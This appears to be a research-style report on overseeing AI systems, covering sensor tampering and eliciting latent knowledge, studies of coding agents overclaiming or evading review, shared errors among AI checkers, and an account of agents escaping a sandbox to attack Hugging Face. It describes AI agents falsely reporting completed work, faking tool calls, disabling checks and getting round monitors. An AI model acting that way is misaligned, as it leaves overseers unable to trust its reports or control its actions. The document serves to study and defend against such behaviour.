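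The comparison fails if whatever fools the camera also fools the holdout sensor. A screen some distance from two neighbouring cameras fools both, even if only one affects the score. Adding more scored cameras can make this worse. The easiest way to fool a single camera might be to interfere with it, but the easiest way to fool a whole grid is probably a good counterfeit, which will also fool any camera the owner has held back. A holdout sensor is more useful if it measures something quite different, such as weight.

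An outside thief, whose motives differ from the planner's, wants to fool the owner and so has a reason to fake every reading the owner might consult. How well the fakes work depends on what the thief knows. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief hasn't noticed, the copy will lack it, and the owner can spot the difference by comparing images from before and after the theft. This doesn't help if the thief put up the screen before the camera took its first picture, or if the thief has the real diamond and can reproduce every detail. Nobody has a general solution to the second case. A thief who can run the prediction system is worse still, because the thief can see its forecast and act differently. For a water board, the outside adversary might be a developer that would lose its contract over a bad result.

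The argument also assumes that the planner's goal depends only on the footage. If the owner retrains the AI whenever the scale disagrees with the camera, the scale begins to influence what the AI learns to do. In *returning to arc* (2026), the Alignment Research Center's returning executive director argues that an AI trained to avoid penalties would have an incentive to stop people detecting the behaviour they penalise. Even redesigning the system from scratch after each alarm weakens the check. A design that passes may be free of tampering or may fool both sensors. Repeated failures suggest that this way of building the system tends to produce tampering, so a pass on the tenth design is less reassuring than a pass on the first.

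Another proposal is to show the extra readings to the people who label the reporter's training cases, so that they make fewer mistakes. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* objects that the reporter might learn to predict all the sensors' readings and then simulate a person who had seen them all. It adds that the AI might infer where the hidden sensors are from the overseer's past actions. In the invented city, the couriers' bookings might be enough to reveal the locations.

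### Checking by experiment

The owner could also wait until the vault appears safe and then check with an experiment. A second AI might, for instance, explain how to build an x-ray machine that would show whether the pedestal was empty. The Alignment Research Center points out that the first AI may already have compromised the instruments that record the result, perhaps beyond repair. It may also have compromised the actuators, the machinery that carries out the experiment, so that what the owner sees is unrelated to the experiment the second AI proposed.

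Overseers could rely on the same sensors and actuators as the AI, so that it would handicap itself by sabotaging them. But by the time it does so, the AI may be working through other tools or copies of itself. It could also make a camera produce a harmless-looking video with the real information hidden in the fine detail, where only the AI would find it, or it might accept the handicap.

An AI asked to expose tampering could also plant signs of it in an untouched vault. If it can do so every time, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the owner no evidence of tampering. Counting the AI's steps does not reliably solve this problem, although exposing real tampering should intuitively take fewer steps than faking it. The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample in which tampering that took 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to expose, while faking the same evidence in an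 untouched vault takes 200. The method works if the AI spent 200 steps tampering, because exposing it takes only 10. If the AI spent 3,100 steps, exposing it takes 300, so the step count makes the heavily tampered vault look less suspicious than an untouched one.

The owner could allow only experiments simple enough for a person to understand. That would make it harder for the second AI to plant evidence, but it would leave a human experimenter working against a much more capable opponent.

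### Hardening the sensors or looking inside the predictor

An overseer who can't trust sensor readings might still learn something from how a model predicts them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond watched by a camera. Normally, the diamond keeps appearing on camera because light bounces off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same. If a thief swaps in a copy between two frames, the picture stays the same because the thief made the copy match. The paper proposes finding the normal explanation inside the model and testing whether it still accounts for each new prediction. If it doesn't, the overseer could reject the plan that led to the prediction without understanding the trick.

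This works only if a different mechanism leaves a difference that someone can find with reasonable effort. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses an analogy from number theory to show how it could fail. To test whether a number n is prime, Fermat's test picks a smaller number a and checks that aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers. One is 561 (3 × 11 × 17), which passes for every choice of a. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons, but a person who had only Fermat's test couldn't tell them apart. Mathematicians have since found better tests, but a predictor might have learned only the equivalent of Fermat's test for "the diamond is there". It would then contain nothing that distinguished a real diamond from a fake.

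For every pair of clearly distinct mechanisms the Alignment Research Center knew of, there was a known efficient test to tell them apart. Even so, its post gives only about a 20 per cent chance that there is a general principle strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Progress since then gives overseers little they can rely on when planning. According to *returning to arc*, the current bottleneck is finding explanations of neural networks' behaviour at all, and the organisation has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

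*Hardening* means making sensors so hard to fool that doing the job properly is easier for an AI than fooling them. An overseer can start now, using redundant sensors, teams that try to defeat them, and other AI systems that look for weaknesses. The Alignment Research Center gives some reasons for optimism. It is hard to imagine a human rebellion today that succeeded and left no trace. Defenders also don't have to prove tampering. They can search the recorded actions and readings for anything odd and reject a plan on slight suspicion.

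But the organisation is wary of depending on this. If a "reading" is whatever ends up in a data centre, an AI that gains control of it can rewrite all the readings, however good the sensors were. The organisation is also frightened by the prospect of the most capable systems all "wanting" to tamper and holding back only because the defenders are physically stronger. If developers keep improving the sensors in response to failures, the AI may behave well for a long time and then fail abruptly.

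One compromise is to harden the sensors just enough that nobody could fool them by accident. Tampering would then take deliberate effort, which might be visible in the part of the AI that proposes plans. The Alignment Research Center considers detecting that effort the main difficulty.

### The problem as a causal diagram

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem with *causal influence diagrams*. These are graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision shows what the AI can see when it decides. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather, and the same variables fit the water utility:

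| Variable | Weather example | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| M, the measurements | Temperature, rain, wind | Chlorine and pressure readings |
| Y, a latent fact | Whether the sun shone | Whether the Harbour's water is contaminated |
| Q, the question | "Was it sunny?" | "Is the water contaminated?" |
| D, the AI's decision | Its answer | Its answer |
| E, the evaluator | The developers' best guess | The board's best guess |
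| U, the AI's score | 1 if D matches E, otherwise 0 | 1 if D matches E, otherwise 0 |

An answer is *truthful* if it gives the real value of Y, and *honest* if it gives the value the AI considers most likely. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthful and honest answers are the same for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations determine Y. This helps developers, who can sometimes check whether an answer is true but usually can't see what an AI believes.

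The remaining theorems are less encouraging. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every optimal AI will give the evaluator's answer, even when it is wrong. Suppose a wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". An AI scored against a second weather station does best by inferring the wind from its other measurements, but an AI scored against the jammed gauge does best by answering "no wind". Similarly, a water board that marked its AI's answers against a log full of overwritten chlorine readings would train the AI to agree with the log.

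The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In training, an AI that aims to say what is true gives the same answers as one that aims to say what the evaluator will believe, so both get full marks. A training method that selects AIs only by their marks may therefore produce the second kind.

That conclusion is weaker than the paper's title. It shows that training may produce a simulator of the evaluator, but not how often. It also depends heavily on the assumption that training has no preference, so the theorem doesn't cover a method that examines the AI's internal workings or tends towards honest systems for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the AI is never mistaken about what it observes. The first two theorems require that the AI's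 answer affect nothing except its score, so they apply to an AI that reports on sensors but not to one that interferes with them.

The diagram does show what a new physical channel contributes. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. Friedl and colleagues treat the telescope as a new arrow into Galle's decision. A laboratory test of the Harbour's water would add an arrow from Y to E. For the addresses the test covered, the board would no longer reward an answer just for being plausible.

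### What worst-case arguments imply for physical checks

Christiano and colleagues study the worst case because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. It also lets them test ideas quickly on paper. They reject a method if they find a single possible failure, however improbable. The Alignment Research Center likewise claims only that its counterexamples are possible and doesn't estimate their probability. These counterexamples are good evidence that no number of cameras is guaranteed to work, but very weak evidence about whether a present-day AI could defeat a particular set of sensors. That question needs experiments, such as the 2023 measurement-tampering benchmark.

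The Alignment Research Center, which constructs these worst cases, thinks that even in fairly pessimistic scenarios, ordinary methods may overcome the problems for a long time, possibly until AI is well beyond human ability. *returning to arc* gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control fail before AI is broadly superhuman, and adds that developers could also apply sound methods badly.

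Many of the counterexamples also give the AI extraordinary physical powers, such as tiny machines that can fake the result of almost any experiment, whereas an AI that runs a water supply has pumps, valves and a database. Suppose sewage has reached all 200 addresses in part of the Harbour, and an outside laboratory tests six of them at random and always detects contamination where it samples. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, the AI would have to make the water test clean at 197 of the 200. If it can do that only by disinfecting the water, passing requires it to do nearly all the work of protecting the residents. Hardening aims for this result, which doesn't depend on the AI being honest or less intelligent than the board.

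If the AI learns the six addresses in advance, however, it needs to treat only six taps. It may not need to treat any if it can reach the laboratory's computer and edit the results. Hacking the computer is a more realistic worry than tiny machines, given that OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company's systems. Tampering with water in 197 places is slow and expensive, but changing six entries in a file takes almost no time or money, and the AI can do it after the courier has delivered the bottles.

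## Experiments on AI reports and on those who check them

To find out how often an AI's account of its own work is wrong, a researcher needs a record of the work that the AI didn't write. Shin had such a record, but used it to test only one narrow instruction on models that are now old. Other researchers have since run larger experiments on newer models. Some have also tested the fixed rules, AI reviewers or people that check the AI's reports.

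### Reports compared with transcripts

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 AI agents long but feasible review jobs and compared their final reports with their transcripts. The test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios, including vetting a collection of mathematical proofs and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The collections range from 100 to more than 500 files, but each is small enough to fit in every model's context window. The prompts asked the agents how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to hide anything. Each agent ran each scenario 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs.

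An agent got credit for a file if its tools returned even one line that appeared in no other file. Even under this lenient rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of runs. An AI judge then compared each report with the list of untouched files. In 52.8 per cent of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't disclose that it had missed files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Overall, 80.4 per cent of incomplete runs produced a misleading report, from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

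Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409, so a claim of a complete review was weak evidence of one. Even if agents had claimed completeness in all 366 complete reviews, only 47 per cent of such claims would have been true.

The agents misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 didn't mention the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs and made a false claim in eight. Claude Fable 5 didn't mention the gap in one of its 53 incomplete runs and made a false claim in 39. An overseer might reduce omissions by requiring a list of unopened files, but needs the transcript to catch a false claim.

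The researchers also used *planted tests*, known problems that someone introduces secretly to see whether a channel reports them. Each scenario contained between one and four defects, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. The agents often missed them:

| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
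| Incomplete, falsely claimed complete | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched everything, mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2 per cent of defects when they had read all the evidence for them and 1.8 per cent when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but their users knew that someone still had to look at the other files.

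An agent can open a file without checking it. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof to sign off, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers could tell that it had missed the error because they had planted the defect, whereas a transcript would have shown only that it had read the file.

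Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 further reviews with six of the models, requiring the models to split the work among subagents in some and prohibiting it in others. Requiring subagents raised the share of planted defects reported from 49.9 to 69.6 per cent. It also reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183 out of 600, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Among the incomplete reviews, however, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent.

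These rates come from only five scenarios, which the researchers built to be demanding and refined mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the rates don't apply to all agent work. The comparison also depends on a transcript that the surrounding software, not the agent, recorded. Agents may be able to interfere with such records elsewhere. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face.

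### Checking where a record came from

A genuine record can also mislead if it is out of date or comes from the wrong place, as some of the Walkerton samples did. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, a system built to catch such problems in computer networks. AI agents change the settings of routers, the devices that direct traffic, and each agent has authority over only part of the network. EvidenceNet doesn't let the agents declare that their own changes have succeeded.

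A fixed *completion contract* lists the observations needed to show that a change has worked. For each one, it names the router to query, the exact command, the result that counts as success and how fresh the result must be. After the agents finish, ordinary software sends the commands. A program called the *evidence broker* stores each complete answer with its source, command, collection time and hash. The hash is a short code computed from the answer's text, and it no longer matches if someone edits that text. The agents can't create or change these records.

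The broker also numbers the state of the network. Each successful configuration command sent through the system raises the number by one and makes all earlier observations stale, so the system must collect them again. A final gate accepts the change only if every required record is present, current, unaltered, from the right source and satisfactory in content. An AI verifier must also approve the change, but it can't override a failed rule.

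Zhang and colleagues tested the gate on dossiers, or sets of records. A checker that read only the content accepted all 27 dossiers in which a record was stale, substituted or from the wrong router. The rules on origin and freshness rejected all 27. Both methods accepted nine clean dossiers and rejected nine that contained current evidence of a fault. The researchers made the 27 by replaying three successful runs, so they are less varied than 27 separate runs would be. The network had a fault in only nine of the 27. In the other 18 it was working, but the records didn't establish that.

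The AI verifier made no difference to these decisions, so the researchers tested it separately. They altered 24 dossiers in ways the gate's rules didn't cover, for example by presenting a monitoring summary as raw output from a device or including an observation that a later one contradicted. Two verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 as well as all six clean dossiers, so their approval had a likelihood ratio of 1 in this test. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24, but the researchers had written its rules specifically to catch these defects. More capable verifiers might have done better.

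EvidenceNet also shows why a log of actions is a poor substitute for observing the result later. In 45 replayed runs, the agents' changes achieved the intended result 32 times. A method that used only the commands and the routers' immediate responses couldn't confirm any of these successes and rejected all 45 runs. EvidenceNet queried the network afterwards and judged all 45 correctly.

The system depends on the assumption by Zhang and colleagues that nobody has compromised the broker, the gate, the software that sends the commands or the routers. A compromised router could return a plausible but false answer, and a digital signature would prove only that the answer came from that router. The system also misses configuration changes made by other means, and checks only what the contract lists. In the invented city, such a broker would stop the AI from passing off last week's chlorine reading,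 or another district's, as today's Harbour reading. But if the AI had added chlorine just upstream of the sensor, the reading would pass every rule.

### Tests written by a second AI

Coding agents often write the tests for their own programs, so a passing result is partly an agent's report on its own work. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, measured what a separate tester adds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote programs for three small online services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans. It worked from a written specification and a few sample tests, and also wrote its own tests.

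A second copy of the model then acted as verifier. It started in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. At first it saw only the specification and the name of the component to test, so the builder's reading of the specification couldn't influence it. The researchers froze the tests it wrote, then let it read the program and add more tests. They also showed the verifier up to six altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch. When a test failed, the builder learned which input had caused the failure and what had happened, but never saw the test's code. The builder could object that the test contradicted the specification.

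The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the researchers measured detection on 46 faults seeded in reference versions of the services. The builder's own tests caught 85.1 per cent of these faults and the verifier's caught 95.4 per cent. The verifier did better on 11 faults, worse on one and the same on the other 34. Some of the gains came from subtle rules that the builder had followed but never tested. For example, the payment service uses a code to prevent a retry from charging a customer twice, and the code should belong to the customer. One seeded fault attached it to the customer's login session instead, and the builder's tests never caught it.

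This verifier is a copy of the builder, but it is still an independent channel in the sense defined earlier because the builder couldn't see or change its tests. GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, caught 85.1 per cent, no more than the builder's own tests did. Sion and April tried only one pairing of models from different companies, so GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester.

The independent tests also produced false alarms. When a program had to pass every test before release, the fresh-context verifier's tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Much of this came from a bug in the researchers' software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program. After the researchers fixed the bug, the tests still blocked a correct program in eight of the 15 runs. Counting only tests that the known-correct reference program passed reduced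 this to two, but an overseer seldom has such a program.

Only 0.7 per cent of this verifier's tests were actually wrong but, as with the board's random checks, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests a program must pass. The experiment couldn't measure how often the rule would stop a faulty program, because the builder never produced one.

The researchers found their bug because a builder objected to its test results. It replied that the failures came from how the tests had been called, and left its program unchanged. The researchers could confirm that it was right by running the tests properly. Overseers should hear objections like this from an AI under review, if they can check them without relying on the AI's word.

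### Models that make the same mistakes

A second AI can't correct a misunderstanding that it shares with the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In the other, which covered 349 models and usually offered more options, the figures were 42.3 and 12.7 per cent.

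Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when the researchers accounted for company and other shared features. When a model graded another model's answers by comparing them with its own, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes they shared.

The random baseline is probably too low, since some wrong options would tempt anyone. The overseer has a problem either way, because the second model is as likely to miss a tempting mistake that both models make separately as one they both learned from the same source.

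Newer results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of questions, but the others could outvote it.

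Overseers often try to avoid shared errors by picking a checker from a different family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models whose weights are public. They looked at how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both accept a share

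p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 25 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will then accept 13 per cent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to about 11 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 20 per cent reduces it to just under 10 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations using one kind of probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. With that probe, shared acceptance of false claims was 9.8 per cent within families and only slightly lower, 8.9 per cent, across them. With another kind of probe, it rose from 8.4 per cent within families to 8.9 across them. An overseer choosing a checker should therefore probably care more about its accuracy than about who built it. Adding many checkers may not help much either.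 Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges supplied only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The overseer asks both models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the overseer can't distinguish them from two models that are right. Up to 37 per cent of what two models' written answers agreed on was false, and the method could establish that at least 11 per cent was false.

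### People checking an agent's work

People might catch errors that AI checkers share, but they usually see the agent's work through a display that summarises it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people can check a web-browsing agent through such a display. The agent's interface, Magentic-UI, shows a text log of the agent's steps alongside screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

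In the first study, participants used the agent for everyday tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

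In the second study, people judged finished tasks using different summaries. They correctly identified 39 per cent of wrong results when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. When people approved a wrong result, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

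The researchers then built an interface that linked each requirement to the evidence for it, and they compared this interface with the original display. People who correctly identified a wrong result took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy was 77.1 per cent with the new interface and 72.9 per cent with the original, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. Since half the results were wrong, someone guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. When people wrongly approved a result, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new interface and 3.6 with the original.

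The new interface relied on the agent's own account of its work. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand, but if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, they marked it as complete too. A green tick could therefore repeat an error in the log while looking like separate confirmation. Participants could search the web themselves, and many redid the task. Some pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

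People with less experience check even less. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training in data visualisation to make and interpret charts with ChatGPT. Across 60 sessions, participants tried to verify the data only three times, mainly by asking ChatGPT about its calculations, so even these checks relied on the same source. Twenty-six sessions produced a poor chart, a factually wrong conclusion or both. ChatGPT identified none of the 42 poor charts as a problem, though it often suggested an optional improvement. Participants still rated their confidence in its output at 3.7 out of 5.

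Two participants got almost identical charts of film budgets and takings over time, but with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had chosen to plot the average per film in one and the yearly total in the other. Both charts could be accurate, but a participant who saw only one had no reason to suspect that another, equally ordinary calculation would reverse the conclusion. The tasks were invented and nobody lost money on a bad chart, so people with more at stake might check more, though they would still need to know which choices to ask about.

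### Detecting measurement tampering from inside a model

Researchers have also tried to detect *measurement tampering* by looking inside the model that predicts the readings. Measurement tampering means changing readings so that an outcome looks good when it isn't. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault problem into an experiment with four datasets.

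The simplest collection uses short computer programs. Each sets up a vault containing a diamond, lets a "protector" and a "robber" act on it, and takes three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed list of the contents includes a diamond. In a genuine success, the diamond is still there and all three measurements are positive. In a fake success, the robber's code may remove the diamond while other code leaves a rock of the same hardness and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents. The other collections contain a puzzle about edited texts, programs that pass their tests but don't work properly, and stories about an AI that may deceive a financial auditor.

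A detection method may learn from simple cases where the measurements are known to match reality. For harder cases, it gets the measurements but not the truth, and has to rank genuine successes above fake ones. One of the more successful methods trains a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests tampering that only partly worked, and then looks for similar internal signs when all the measurements agree. This method beat simple approaches on the stories and the edited texts, but fell well short of a model trained on the true answers. No method made much progress on the faulty programs.

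The models were small even for 2023, and the researchers created the tampering themselves. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can recognise particular tricks in a model that has learned to predict their results. It does not measure how often an AI would find and use such tricks.

In a follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the same group relates the problem to training strong models on labels from weaker ones. They think detecting tampering is more likely to prove feasible than solving the weak-to-strong problem in general. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tested detectors that look for unusual internal activity. They detected anomalies well on some tasks, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. The researchers suggest that the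 technique may suit low-stakes uses and that high-stakes ones would need better methods.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) lists studies in which agents disabled built-in checks, leaked the answers or falsified intermediate measurements, so researchers can now draw on documented cases of tampering as well as invented ones. The paper examines agents that modify the software they run on. If such an agent weakens a check, later versions inherit the change, so the damage can accumulate.

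### Careless agents and strategic ones

Most of these experiments show how well checks catch carelessness. The agents in OverclaimBench were given nothing to hide, and they left whole files unopened while software recorded their every action. Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations that don't require a plan to deceive. Training may have rewarded reports that sounded complete, or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, and so never learned to distinguish doing it from claiming it.

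The detection rates in these studies are probably higher than they would be for an agent that adapts to the check. An agent could easily beat the OverclaimBench measure by printing one distinctive line from every file, which would earn it credit for touching them all while it read nothing else. The planted defects would probably still expose it, provided it couldn't tell where they were. Zhang and colleagues altered their own records while the broker remained honest, and the seeded faults in Sion and April's study were small edits that nobody had designed to evade the verifier.

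Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Smyth and colleagues used neutral, realistic prompts to make this less likely, and note that the true rate of false claims would be higher than the measured rate if agents overclaim more when they think nobody is watching. An agent that is honest only during tests is a more serious problem for an overseer. Suppose 5 per cent of agents are like this and always pass, while ordinary agents pass 20 per cent of the time. About 21 per cent of the agents that pass will then be honest only during tests, so a pass should make the overseer more suspicious. If ordinary agents passed 90 per cent of the time, a pass would barely change the overseer's estimate.

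Researchers can test a check against deliberate opposition by telling a model to defeat it. As with the model told to play the prosecutor, this doesn't show whether the model would try to defeat the check without being told to.

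## Deployed AI systems: what they reported and what exposed the errors

Records of ordinary use show what agents do when nobody has planted a defect or told them to cheat. But nobody knows in advance which of the agents' reports are false, so people need other evidence to identify them. In the most serious cases of 2026, that evidence came from outside the company running the AI, or from files the company had kept for months without reading.

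### Misleading reports in everyday coding

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 real coding agent sessions. They came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and agents, and from Transluce, the AI research organisation that published the study. Zhang looked for *overselling*, where an agent presents its work as more complete or better verified than the transcript suggests, and *monitor evasion*, where an agent weakens the review of its work without the user's permission. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. Other agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

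Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.8 per cent contained severe overselling and 1.9 per cent contained severe monitor evasion. The figures for Transluce's own sessions were 0.1 and 0.0 per cent.

A language model made these judgements using a rubric for each behaviour, with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples. Claude Fable drafted the rubrics, and people reviewed and rewrote them. The judging model decided whether the behaviour was present, whether the case was a close call and whether it was severe. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

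If the judge wrongly flagged 1 per cent of good sessions, more than half of a 1.8 per cent rate would be false alarms. Zhang took particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases, and this seems to have worked on Transluce's own sessions. The judge flagged only 0.1 per cent of them for severe overselling, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much higher. It may have made more mistakes on SWE-chat, where the users and tasks were different, and a rubric designed to avoid false alarms probably misses some real cases. The differences in users and tasks also mean that Transluce's low rates don't show that its agents are more honest. Zhang warns against comparing models, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

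Smaller falsehoods are much more common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and obtained 435 usable work reports, one per session. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or asserted more than the records established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

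This is about 20 times Zhang's rate for severe overselling in the same collection. The difference comes largely from what each study counted. Yang and colleagues included minor claims, and some that might have been true but had no support in the records. A long report is also more likely to contain an error. If it makes 20 claims and each independently has a 2.3 per cent chance of being unfaithful, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one is. The higher figure is therefore more useful to an overseer who needs every statement to be right, and the lower one is a better starting point for an overseer worried about serious deception.

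To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Overstated success accounted for 69.3 per cent. The others misreported what the agent had observed, cited evidence that didn't apply or gave a faulty technical explanation. In one case, an agent reported that its change to a program would ensure that certain database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same missing-table errors. The agent found only then that its new code was discarding every instruction it should have run. The agent had written both the code and the report, but it had no influence over what the server did when the user restarted it. Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

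An AI can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra their list of common errors, along with each report and the records that preceded it. Its judgements scored 93 per cent on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points more than when they only asked the model to find unfaithful claims. But the records limit this kind of check. When the researchers classified the 395 challenged claims, they had to set aside 56, about one in seven, because the records didn't establish what had happened. Even a more capable checker couldn't settle those claims from the transcript alone.

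Overseers outside a company often can't tell whether anyone does such checks. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about AI agents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation). Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them. Only four clearly described a validator independent of the agent, only two clearly described a way to recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly described a way for affected people to challenge it. These figures count documents rather than systems, and companies may have controls they don't describe. A research paper on teaching agents to use tools also has little reason to discuss appeals. But Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents with a lot of operational detail, so a more typical selection would probably describe even fewer of these controls.

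### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test of their hacking ability, aiming to score well on the test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Because the attack ran through both companies' systems, each company had its own records of it.

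Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise in its security records, and that a combination of these signals revealed the break-in. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. It concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but didn't know which model had powered it.

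Commercial AI services refused to help with the analysis because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It also meant the investigation didn't depend on a model from the company whose agents had attacked, although Hugging Face couldn't have known yet which company that was.

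Hugging Face's evidence was not completely out of the agents' reach. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to some of its computer clusters, and attackers with that much access can sometimes alter security records. The company could raise the alarm from its own records, but it needed traces from the agents' side for much of the later reconstruction of what they had done. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions recovered from the agent's logs on a code sandbox.

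OpenAI had received several warnings before the break-in. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board |
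| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the known routes and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts | OpenAI investigated and stopped the tests |

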